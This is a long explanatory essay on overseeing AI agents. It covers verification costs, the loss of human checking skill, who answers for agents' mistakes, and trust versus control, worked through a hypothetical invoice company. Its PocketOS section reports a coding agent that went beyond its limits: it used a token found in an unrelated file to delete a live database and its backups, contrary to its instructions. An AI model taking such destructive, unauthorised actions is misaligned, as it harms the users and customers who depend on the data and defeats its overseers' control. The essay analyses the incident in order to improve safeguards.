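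A better AI can have the same effect. If the quick worker has a verification skill of only 0.1, she works by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. At 68% accuracy, she delegates everything without checking. The share of tasks done right then drops from 75% to 68%, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 5.7. The AI has to reach about 74% accuracy before the institution is as well off as it was at 65%.

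Huang and colleagues chose these values for illustration, and the harm in these examples depends on the AI being less accurate than the worker. Once an agent is more accurate than the person it replaces, delegation improves the results even if nobody checks the work. The model also covers only one task, but a manager who saw a clerk's accuracy drop from 75% to 65% over hundreds of tasks would probably act. The danger is greater where failures take months to appear, or where nobody knew how accurate the work was before the agent took over.

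### Cheap to automate, costly to verify

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They compare two costs. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result depends on human time and experience, and on how long it takes for mistakes to show, so it falls much more slowly if at all. Together the two costs divide work into four zones:

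| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial Zone": matching an invoice to a purchase order | "Runaway Risk Zone": judging whether a consultant's 300 hours of advice were worth the bill |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human Artisan Zone": settling a dispute with a supplier in person | "Pure Tacit Zone": sensing which supplier will still be loyal in a crisis |

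The verifiable share is the part of agents' work that people have the resources to check. At a hypothetical company, a clerk has 50 hours for checking, which is enough to cover all 1,000 invoices an agent processes. If the company grows and the agent processes 10,000, she can check only a tenth of them in the same time, although the agent's cost per invoice has hardly changed.

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were among the first AI products to spread widely, since a person can judge the output in seconds. They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too costly to verify. A firm that deploys an unverified agent for such work keeps the gains while others bear some of the losses, so deployment can be rational for each firm even when it is bad for everyone collectively. For instance, an accounting firm might sell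 audits that nobody has properly checked, and investors would bear some of the losses if the accounts were wrong.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a model in which firms can verify too much as well as too little. When all firms verify more, agents do more useful work and wages rise, which reduces the return that each owner expected from verifying. More verification also has the benefit of making shared losses less likely, and either effect can be larger.

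### Does verification have to take human time?

For many tasks, verification doesn't have to stay tied to human hours, so the argument that the gap will keep widening need not hold for them. The rule that compares the warehouse's glove count with the invoice costs about the same for 10,000 invoices as for 1,000. The same is true of software tests. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, without needing more of the testers' time as the number of commands grew.

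Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems can share blind spots. Kohli's nine judges, which were worth barely two independent votes, are good evidence for this concern. But it applies most to a second model that reads the same material and answers the same question, and much less to a count from the warehouse or a test run on the finished program. Verification takes less work when somebody finds independent evidence that a machine can compare with the agent's output, and much of the remaining human work is setting up that comparison.

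The number of items audited doesn't have to grow with the agent's workload. A random sample of 200 invoices estimates the error rate with almost the same precision whether the company has 2,000 invoices or 200,000.

The consultant's bill is harder to check. The company can't count good advice the way it counts stock in a warehouse, and it may need years to find out whether the advice was right. Checking a sample doesn't help when nobody can say which items in it are correct. Catalini and colleagues' assumption seems sound for this kind of work. The important uncertainty is how much of the economy consists of such work, which they model but do not measure.

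### Where future reviewers come from

Paying people to check an agent's work only helps if they can recognise errors. Catalini and colleagues describe two ways in which agents could reduce the number of people who can. In the "Missing Junior Loop", companies automate the routine work through which beginners used to become experts. In the "Codifier's Curse", experts turn their knowledge into training data, which helps build the systems that replace them.

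Bainbridge had a similar worry about the operators who would succeed those who had run plants manually. At the invoice company, automating a junior clerk's work saves a salary now but may leave nobody able to check the agent in ten years. Anthropic's shift away from junior technical hiring fits this account, but companies cut junior hiring for many reasons, and it doesn't show that fewer people will become experts later. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) uses a model to show that more AI assistance can lower productivity when people's skill depends on how they work.

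Existing experts can lose skill too. *The Institutional Window* (2026), drawing on work by Singh and colleagues, calculates the smallest share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how much people learn from dealing with a failure, and *γ* is how quickly skill fades without practice. A more reliable AI produces fewer failures to learn from, so people have to do a larger share of the work themselves. If *φ* is ten times *γ*, that share rises from 50% at a failure rate of 10% to 91% at a failure rate of 1%. A company would struggle to follow this rule, because it assigns the least work to the most reliable agents.

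The extreme result depends on assuming that people learn nothing from checking correct work. *The Institutional Window* points out that the required share still rises with reliability as long as people learn less from correct work than from failures, but much less steeply. If they learn a fifth as much from checking a correct output as from dealing with a failure, the share rises only from 26% to 32%. How much people learn from active checking therefore matters more than the paradox, and needs to be tested in experiments. A clerk probably learns something from a correct invoice if she reads the delivery note and works out the amount herself, but probably not if she just clicks "approve".

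### A reserve of skill

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (September 2026), Gan and Gan propose that organisations treat checking skill as a reserve to be maintained before it is needed. An organisation would first name an error it must be able to detect, then work out what evidence would remain if its usual automated check failed. Finally, it would test whether its people could keep detecting the error without that check until help or new training took effect.

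The proposal is based on a model in which human skill and an automated checker both help to detect errors. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while the checker works, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs invests less in skill. In a numerical example, Gan and Gan compare two such organisations:

| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
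|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the better checker does no routine practice. It starts rebuilding its skill as soon as the checker fails, and within ten periods the gap narrows to six percentage points. Skipping practice need not be a mistake, because decision makers in the model foresee the loss of skill and the better checker reduces the lowest achievable total cost. An organisation that can tolerate a few bad weeks may reasonably accept the risk, but accepting it may not be reasonable for a hospital or an air traffic service.

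An organisation that needs a guaranteed minimum level of skill has to hold more than that in advance. If it loses 10% of its skill per period and new training takes four periods to count, it must start with about 37% more than it needs. In the example, guaranteeing that staff detect at least half of all errors during any failure adds about 15% to total cost with the best checker. Reviewers can also compensate by being more suspicious. If they accept false alarms on 20% of good items instead of 5%, detection at the start of the failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, but somebody has to deal with the extra alarms.

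The evidence that skill fades is suggestive. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy at several centres. After doctors began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer, the share of their colonoscopies done without AI that found one fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is close to measuring what matters here, how well people detect problems unaided after working with AI. But the study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain some of the fall.

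In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. Other simulator research found that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the thinking skills needed to fly by hand. This is worrying for office work, which depends on thinking skills. Gan and Gan accept that none of this evidence isolates the full process, from less practice to weaker detection to slow recovery, and propose a long-term study to test it.

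### Can training replace the routine work?

Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. These rules are easy to enforce, but they mostly measure activity. Gan and Gan would also directly measure how many errors people detect without the automated check.

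One objection to preserving routine work is that training can build skill better. After the first few hundred invoices, a clerk learns nothing from most of them, while an exercise can present a year's worth of difficult cases in an afternoon. Gan and Gan agree that practice need not come from real production, and they cite research in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI-driven practice to help people gain expertise faster, which would weaken the Missing Junior Loop they describe.

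The option of training people through exercises is a strong objection to the claim that automation must destroy expertise, but it gives less reason to predict that expertise will survive. Routine work used to train people while paying for itself, whereas a company has to choose to spend money on exercises. It may also hesitate to train a junior clerk who could then take her skills to a competitor. Exercises also leave out the cases their designers didn't think of, which do turn up in real invoices.

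A mixture is probably cheapest. The invoice company could have a clerk process 50 of its 1,000 routine invoices from scratch, with the agent's answers hidden until she has finished. Each would take about seven minutes longer than with the agent, so the practice would add roughly six hours of work. Exercises built from past errors could cover the rare cases. To test whether this is enough, the company could occasionally give her a batch of invoices with planted errors and no warnings from the agent or the software. If she used to catch 15 out of 20 errors and now catches eight, the company has lost some of its ability to check the agent, even if the agent has been working perfectly.

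## Who answers for an agent's mistakes

A clerk who has lost the skill to check an agent's work may still have her name on every payment she approves. If one of those payments goes to a criminal, her manager will probably question her first. How much blame she deserves depends on what she could have done and what other people had decided before the request reached her.

### One fraudulent payment among 200

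Suppose a fraudster breaks into the email of a supplier, Harlow Packaging, and sends the invoice company a copy of a genuine $7,400 bill with a different bank account on it. The bill matches a purchase order and a delivery record. Nobody has told the agent to pay only the accounts in the supplier records, so it accepts the new account. Because the amount is above $5,000, the agent asks the clerk for approval, but the request shows only the supplier, the amount and the order number. She approves it along with 199 other requests that day, and the money is lost.

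A question about who is responsible can be about causing the loss, having a duty to prevent it, being accountable for it (having to explain it and put things right) or being liable for it (having to pay under the law). The answers differ:

| | Helped cause the loss | Duty to prevent it | Accountable | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes, by accepting the new account | None | No, though its log is evidence | No |
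| Clerk | Yes, by approving the payment | To check what the request showed her | For her own approval | Rarely |
| Ruth Adler, who owns the agent's role | Yes, by leaving out a rule about new accounts | To set the rules and give the clerk enough time and evidence | For the whole arrangement | Rarely |
| The company | Yes, through its staff | To run a sound payment process | To Harlow and the auditors | Yes, it probably still owes Harlow $7,400 |
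| The agent's vendor | Perhaps, if its standard request hides the account | Whatever it promised or the law requires | To the company | Only if the contract or the law makes it so |

The fraudster is the main culprit and owes the money back, but the company may never find them. Paying a criminal doesn't normally settle a debt to a supplier, so the company may have to pay twice. It could try to recover the loss from its bank or the vendor. Employers can rarely recover much from a clerk for ordinary carelessness, though the law varies between countries.

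Shi and DiFranzo adopt a definition of accountability in which a person answers to a forum that can question them, judge them and require a correction. A log can be evidence for the forum, but it can't replace it. At the invoice company, the forum might be a meeting where the finance director asks Adler why the request left out the bank account and can make her change it.

The clerk's workload matters too, because she could not properly check 200 requests in a working day. If she had received only 20, and this one had come with a warning about the new account, she would be much more responsible for the mistake and Adler much less. The company would owe Harlow the same amount in both cases.

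### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

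Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But they acted on wrong information, and managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident and chose not to shut the reactor down.

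She sees the same danger for people who supervise AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver was at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors eventually charged the driver but not Uber.

Like the control room, the invoice clerk's screen hides the fact she most needs. If the company's investigation ends with "approved by the clerk", the company may give her a warning and leave the screen as it is. That would be unfair to her, and it would also cost the company money, because the next clerk would approve the next fraud.

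Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her article doesn't show how often operators become crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. Not every operator who gets blamed is one. An overseer who had the evidence, the time and the power to refuse, but didn't check, deserves much of the blame.

### When people really are in control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for people to control a system in the sense that matters for responsibility. This idea of control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, but the paper also applies it to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

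The first condition, tracking, is that the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The invoice company wants to pay only those it owes, so an unconfirmed change of account is a relevant fact. An agent that treats the new account like any other fails this condition.

The other condition, tracing, is that the system's actions must always be traceable to at least one designer or operator who properly understands both the technology and their own moral responsibility. The clerk's name is on the $7,400 payment, but she did not know that the agent would accept an account number from an invoice. If Adler did not know either, neither of the two people named in the records understood the risk. A company can test for this before anything goes wrong by asking the people it holds responsible what the agent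 would do with an invoice that gives a new account number.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A $40 payment that nobody looks at can be under meaningful human control if the bank blocks payments to unfamiliar accounts and Adler understands what the block does and doesn't prevent. A person approved the payment to the fraudster, but it failed the tracking condition and probably the tracing condition too.

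The conditions are less helpful for dividing responsibility. Tracing requires at least one suitable person, but several people may each have understood part of the problem. People can also disagree about how much understanding is enough and whose reasons count. Harlow, for example, wants its money today, while the company wants time to confirm the account.

### Does naming an approver settle it?

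A company might try to avoid these difficulties by naming one person who approves the agent's actions and answers for them. The best argument for this is that if nobody is named, nobody has a reason to act. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments with teams of AI agents partly support this argument, since naming one safety lead worked better than making every agent responsible.

Responsibility for a mistake can also easily become unclear when an agent's work crosses departments. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) gives the example of an agent that explains a company's parental leave policy, calculates how much leave an employee can take, suggests a plan and files the request. If the agent applies the policy wrongly, the HR, IT and compliance departments could each assume that another is responsible. James Cook of IBM told Aquino that the company must make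 clear which department is responsible.

But the safety lead in those experiments could change any file, while the invoice clerk can't change what her screen shows. Being named gives her a reason to act but not the means. It may also give other people less reason to act, because once every payment carries her approval, Adler has less cause to improve the request, and the vendor can say that a human agreed to the payment.

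So the claim is half right. Naming someone settles whom to ask first, but not whether that person could have prevented the mistake. Jarmak gives a better rule in a section heading: "Assign responsibility only where control exists." Under this rule, the clerk and Adler at the invoice company would each answer for what they can change. The clerk would answer for comparing the documents in front of her, and Adler for the agent's rules, what the clerk sees and how many requests she gets.

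### The PocketOS deletion

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies each control part of a system. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token (a kind of password for software) that it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too. Crane told Aquino that he watched it happen on his computer, so live monitoring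 did not prevent the loss.

Each party controlled something that could have prevented the loss or made it smaller:

| | What it controlled | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Which action to take about the login problem | Asking Crane before deleting anything |
| PocketOS, the user | The agent's instructions, the files and tokens within its reach, and any backups kept elsewhere | Keeping the token away from the agent, and a recent backup with another provider |
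| Cursor, the tool maker | The checks between the model's decision and the command | Blocking the command or asking for approval |
| Railway, the infrastructure provider | What each token permits, how fast a deletion takes effect and where it stores backups | A delay before deletion, and a clearer warning about the token's powers |

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that real limits must be in the token system and the software that carries out deletions. The same applies to PocketOS, which relied on those instructions while a powerful token was in a file the agent could read.

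Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data. He says Railway's tokens cannot be limited and each one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. In a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some tied to one project or environment. He admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

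Both may be partly right. A token tied to the staging environment should have kept the agent away from the live database. But the project and workspace tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted by where they work, and his post doesn't mention a token that could change web addresses but not delete data.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as a written confession. It is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action without access to the actual cause. Shi and DiFranzo warn more generally about letting the system that acted also explain the action. The confession also does not make the agent accountable, since nobody can require it to repair the damage.

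Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. That description directs attention to the customer and the agent, but he also acknowledged that the agent had used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. A volume deleted on Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a deletion through this route took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to this route and for backups.

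Railway was probably in the best position to prevent the loss, because one change to its system protected every customer, including those who had never thought about tokens. PocketOS shares the responsibility because it chose to give an agent access to a computer that held the token, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. Cursor's share is harder to judge, because Crane quotes its marketing about "destructive guardrails" but doesn't say whether he had set the agent to run commands without asking. He also leaves open how much responsibility Anthropic bears for what the model did.

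The car rental businesses controlled none of this. On the Saturday, customers came to collect cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. On the Sunday, Railway recovered the data from its own disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. The rental businesses' contracts were with PocketOS, so PocketOS had to answer to them whatever Cursor and Railway had done.

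### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets some of the most explicit legal duties on human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

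Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Naming a clerk in a policy would not satisfy this if she lacked the power to refuse a payment. Both articles place their duties on organisations. The organisation must equip the overseer, so the Act gives some protection against moral crumple zones, at least in principle.

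These duties do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

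Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A company that buys an agent in 2027 might therefore never have to comply with Article 26 for it, but agents change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

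The invoice agent is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III, and paying suppliers is none of these. The company might come under the employment rules, though, if it used AI to rate the clerk's performance from her approval log.

One weaker duty already covers nearly every company that uses AI at work. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Since the July amendment, they must instead take measures to help staff develop it. The invoice company should therefore take some steps to teach its clerk about the agent, but the law doesn't specify how well she must understand it.

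Singapore has taken a different approach. IMDA's 2026 framework is voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to make people meaningfully accountable, and to divide responsibilities clearly among staff and with outside suppliers such as model developers and tool makers. PocketOS shows why outside suppliers matter. Neither the AI Act's oversight duties nor the Singapore framework specifies who bears a loss like the $7,400. That still depends on contracts and each country's ordinary law.

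### Amazon changes its sign-off rules

Amazon changed its rules after incidents that involved AI tools, though it disputes how much AI had to do with them. In December 2025, a service that customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud was interrupted. A senior employee told the *Financial Times*, in remarks quoted by The Stack, that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which gave an engineer broader permissions than expected, and said the same thing could happen with any tool. It still began requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covered access by agents.

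Larger failures followed on Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Under the new rules, which a senior vice president called "controlled friction", engineers had to record each change in an approval tool and get two people to review it.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. That denial may be compatible with the reported reset,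 which seems to cover changes to critical systems whether or not they were made with AI.

Amazon's explanation of the one incident is a good test of Elish's idea. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error and said the cause was unrelated to AI. The engineer chose to follow the advice, but other people had left the wiki out of date and connected the tool to it. Amazon also acknowledged that its own systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

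Amazon has not published what the extra review cost. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the 335 systems had ten changes a week and each change needed 20 minutes of added review. Over 90 days, the reviews would take about 14,400 hours and cost $1.4 million at $100 an hour. NDTV reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March alone, so on these invented figures the review would cost about 23 cents per lost order. Delaying useful changes could easily cost more than the reviewers' time.

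According to the internal documents, the 5 March outage came from a change that somebody deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process. A second reviewer would not have stopped it, because nobody had submitted the change for review. To prevent a repeat, Amazon would need software that blocks any change without a recorded approval.

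## Trust: when an organisation may check less

Software that blocks every unapproved change would protect Amazon whether or not it trusts its engineers. But no company can foresee every harmful action or review every action that looks harmless, so at some point it must let an employee or an AI agent act unchecked. Whether that is reasonable depends on its reasons for trusting that employee or agent.

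### What trust is

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Ruth Adler, the invoice company's accounts manager, trusts the agent if she is willing to let it pay an invoice that nobody will check, even though the company could lose the money.

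Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people act on their trust only when it exceeds the risk they perceive. Adler may therefore let the agent pay a $40 invoice but not an $80,000 one, even though her opinion of it is the same in both cases.

Trust differs from reliability, confidence and control. Reliability is how often the agent gets invoices right, whatever anybody thinks of it. Mayer and colleagues follow the sociologist Luhmann in distinguishing trust from confidence, which means expecting no trouble without having considered the alternatives. A clerk who has never wondered whether the agent could misread a delivery note is confident in the agent but has not decided to trust it. Control reduces what the company can lose. If the bank refuses all payments to unfamiliar accounts, Adler doesn't need to trust the agent not to make them.

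Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. People can reasonably disagree about whether an AI agent is more like an employee or the weather. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, avoid this question with a broader definition that is enough for deciding how much to check. They define trust as the attitude that a person or a machine will help somebody achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

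### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Mayer and colleagues identify three grounds for trusting someone. Ability means having the skills for a particular kind of task. Integrity means following principles that the trusting party accepts. Benevolence means wanting to help that party for reasons other than profit.

Ability applies to an AI agent with little change, since a company can test whether the agent reads invoices correctly. Integrity applies partly, because one sign of it in a person is that their actions match their words, and Adler can compare the agent's reports with its log or test whether it follows its rules under pressure. But an agent can have good rules and still break them, as happened when an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

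Benevolence is the hardest to apply. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers, so Adler would have to consider the vendor's intentions. A vendor that charges for each invoice processed may earn more if its agent seldom stops to ask. The vendor also has a reason to make the agent accurate, because it wants to keep its customers, but this is self-interest rather than benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' sense.

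Lee and See replace the three grounds with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They report that trust is fragile when it depends on only one of these. People can also trust a system before they have used it. In one experiment Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of a system's purpose trusted it highly from the start. A vendor's brochure could have the same effect on Adler.

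### Matching trust to the task

Mayer and colleagues write that the question "Do you trust them?" needs a second question, "trust them to do what?" Lee and See develop this idea, calling trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust automation too much misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did this when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers trusted them too little and gave up their benefits.

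Trust also needs to be specific, differing between tasks and changing when conditions change. The invoice agent gets 4% of all invoices wrong, but under exception review its error rate was 25% on the 100 held invoices and 1.7% on the other 900. A clerk who treats every invoice as 96% safe trusts the agent too much on the held invoices and too little on the rest.

Making people generally more suspicious may not help. In one condition of an experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though this needs more research.

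### Watching the work or measuring the result

How much an organisation must rely on trust depends partly on what it can observe. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, divides work by whether managers understand how to produce the result and whether they can measure it:

| | Managers can measure the result | Managers cannot measure the result |
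|---|---|---|
| They understand the process | Watch the work or measure the result (the Apollo Moon programme) | Watch the work (a tin-can factory) |
| They don't understand the process | Measure the result (a fashion boutique) | Rely on shared values (a research laboratory) |

In a tin-can factory, workers and machines that follow the right steps produce proper cans, so a manager doesn't need to inspect the cans. Nobody can write rules for choosing next season's dresses, but a boutique's owner can measure each buyer's sales and the price cuts on leftover stock. For Apollo, NASA could have checked either the steps or the results. It watched every step because the consequences of a single failure would have been too serious.

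The laboratory can do neither, because the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades. It therefore hires scientists whose long training has taught them to value good research, and maintains those values through seminars, conferences and journals. Ouchi calls this "clan" control.

An agent's work can fall into any of the four groups. Paying an ordinary invoice is like Apollo, because the company can check either the agent's steps or the payment. When a supplier changes its bank account, the company may not learn for weeks whether the new account is genuine, but it can confirm that the agent held the payment until somebody phoned the supplier. Some programming is more like the boutique. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes agents at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that work overnight to improve measured results.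 One team uses them to reduce a program's memory use.

*Organizational control two functions*, a study of employees at five levels of hierarchy, found that watching behaviour and measuring output have different causes, so managers don't simply swap one for the other. They measured output when they needed to show others evidence of performance. The invoice company might want error rates for its auditors even if Adler could supervise the agent well enough from its log.

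### When neither method works

Agents are hardest to supervise in work like the laboratory's, such as judging whether a consultant's advice was worth its price. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that human organisations depend on motivation, identity and socialisation, whereas an agent reviews work because its role, prompt, permissions and validation rules make it do so. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that companies count on trusted employees to recognise exceptional circumstances and hold back even when they have permission to act. Companies cannot assume that an agent will do this.

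One objection is that developers already train values into their models. Anthropic creates ambiguous situations for training its model Claude and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions. The written principles that shape the training also favour raising concerns and asking for clarification. This training resembles a professional education, and every copy of a model has had the same training.

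But Ouchi thought that clan control would not work with high staff turnover, and a vendor may replace an agent's model several times a year. The company also has no good way to test whether the agent's values carry over to work the company cannot judge. A person should still make the decision about the consultant's bill. The agent can do the parts that somebody can check, such as comparing the hours billed with the contract.

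### Does trust replace control?

Ouchi concludes that people who work together must either trust each other or monitor each other closely. Mayer and colleagues expect trust to replace supervision in self-directed teams, where managers cannot watch everyone. They warn that strong control can prevent trust from developing, because nobody can tell whether a person behaves well by choice or because of the control. Employees who feel watched may resent it and behave worse.

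The opposite view is that control makes trust possible. Lee and See describe contracts, regulations and legal recourse as safety nets that make it easier to trust a stranger. Adomaitis, who studies agents at the research institute RISE, argues that people can trust a process without giving up control if they have good signals and can stop it at the right points.

Resentment is not a problem with an invoice agent, but its good behaviour is still hard to interpret. If the bank has blocked every payment to an unfamiliar account for a year, the absence of fraud does not show that the agent can recognise a fraudulent invoice, so Adler has no reason to remove the block. She could learn more by counting how often the agent tried to make such payments; 12 attempts, for example, would show that it still needs the block.

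For agents, the second view is closer to the truth, although control increases reliance rather than trust itself. A daily cap of $10,000 doesn't improve Adler's opinion of the agent. It limits the possible loss enough for her to let the agent work alone, though she still has to trust it with everything the cap allows.

Checks can also be too strict. Adomaitis describes an experiment in which a group of agents spent two weeks building a large software product. When every intermediate result needed perfect validation, the agents got stuck in loops. They made progress once they could continue with imperfect code and fix it later. Fixing errors later works for a draft program, but not for a payment that the company cannot recover.

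### Earning trust by a clean record

An agent can earn trust if a company checks a random sample of its work and finds no errors. Suppose the true error rate is *q*. The chance that *k* randomly chosen invoices are all correct is

(1 − *q*)^*k*

If *q* is 1%, this chance falls below 5% when *k* reaches 299. A company that has checked 299 invoices and found them all correct can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1%. Lijo gives the rule of thumb that the sample must be about 3 divided by the error rate:

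| Error rate the company wants to claim, at most | Invoices to check, all correct | Clerk's time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 hours |

For routine invoices, 1% is also the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. Fifteen hours of careful work could therefore justify ending routine checks on them.

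The invoices must be a random sample of those the agent would pay without asking, and the clerk must find every error in them. If she finds only three-quarters of errors, she needs 398 clean invoices instead of 299. For this audit she should open every delivery note, even if she normally relies on the screen.

The company must also set the rule before it starts. If it restarts the test after each error until the agent passes, an agent with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Good agents also often fail the test: one that gets only 0.5% of invoices wrong has a 22% chance of passing on the first attempt. The company could instead decide in advance to check 473 invoices and allow one error, which supports the same claim.

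### When the count starts again

A clean record applies to a particular agent doing a particular kind of work. Shajari argues that a new model, tool or set of instructions can invalidate the evidence that justified an agent's authority. A change in conditions can also invalidate it, even if the agent stays the same. In Shajari's example, a trading agent was tested under normal market conditions, and a severe disruption makes those tests irrelevant. A wave of forged invoices might have the same effect on the invoice agent's record.

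The company needs to count its checks of a new type of invoice separately. If a tenth of its invoices are complex, a random sample of 299 contains only about 30 of them. Even if the agent handled all 30 correctly, that result supports only the claim that it gets at most 9.5% of complex invoices wrong.

New models are usually better, but one may still read a particular supplier's invoices worse than the old model did, so the count restarts with every new model. A restart takes 15 hours, about half the 29 hours that exception review saves on a month's 1,000 invoices. The company can restart a few times a year and still save time, but weekly restarts would take more time than exception review saves.

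The company can begin more cheaply by saving the invoices it has already checked and running the new model on them in a test system, where software compares the results with the known answers. This would catch many problems before the agent pays anybody, but it would miss problems with new layouts. The result also becomes less informative if staff keep adjusting the agent until it passes the same invoices. The company therefore still needs a smaller audit of new invoices.

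### Errors too rare to count

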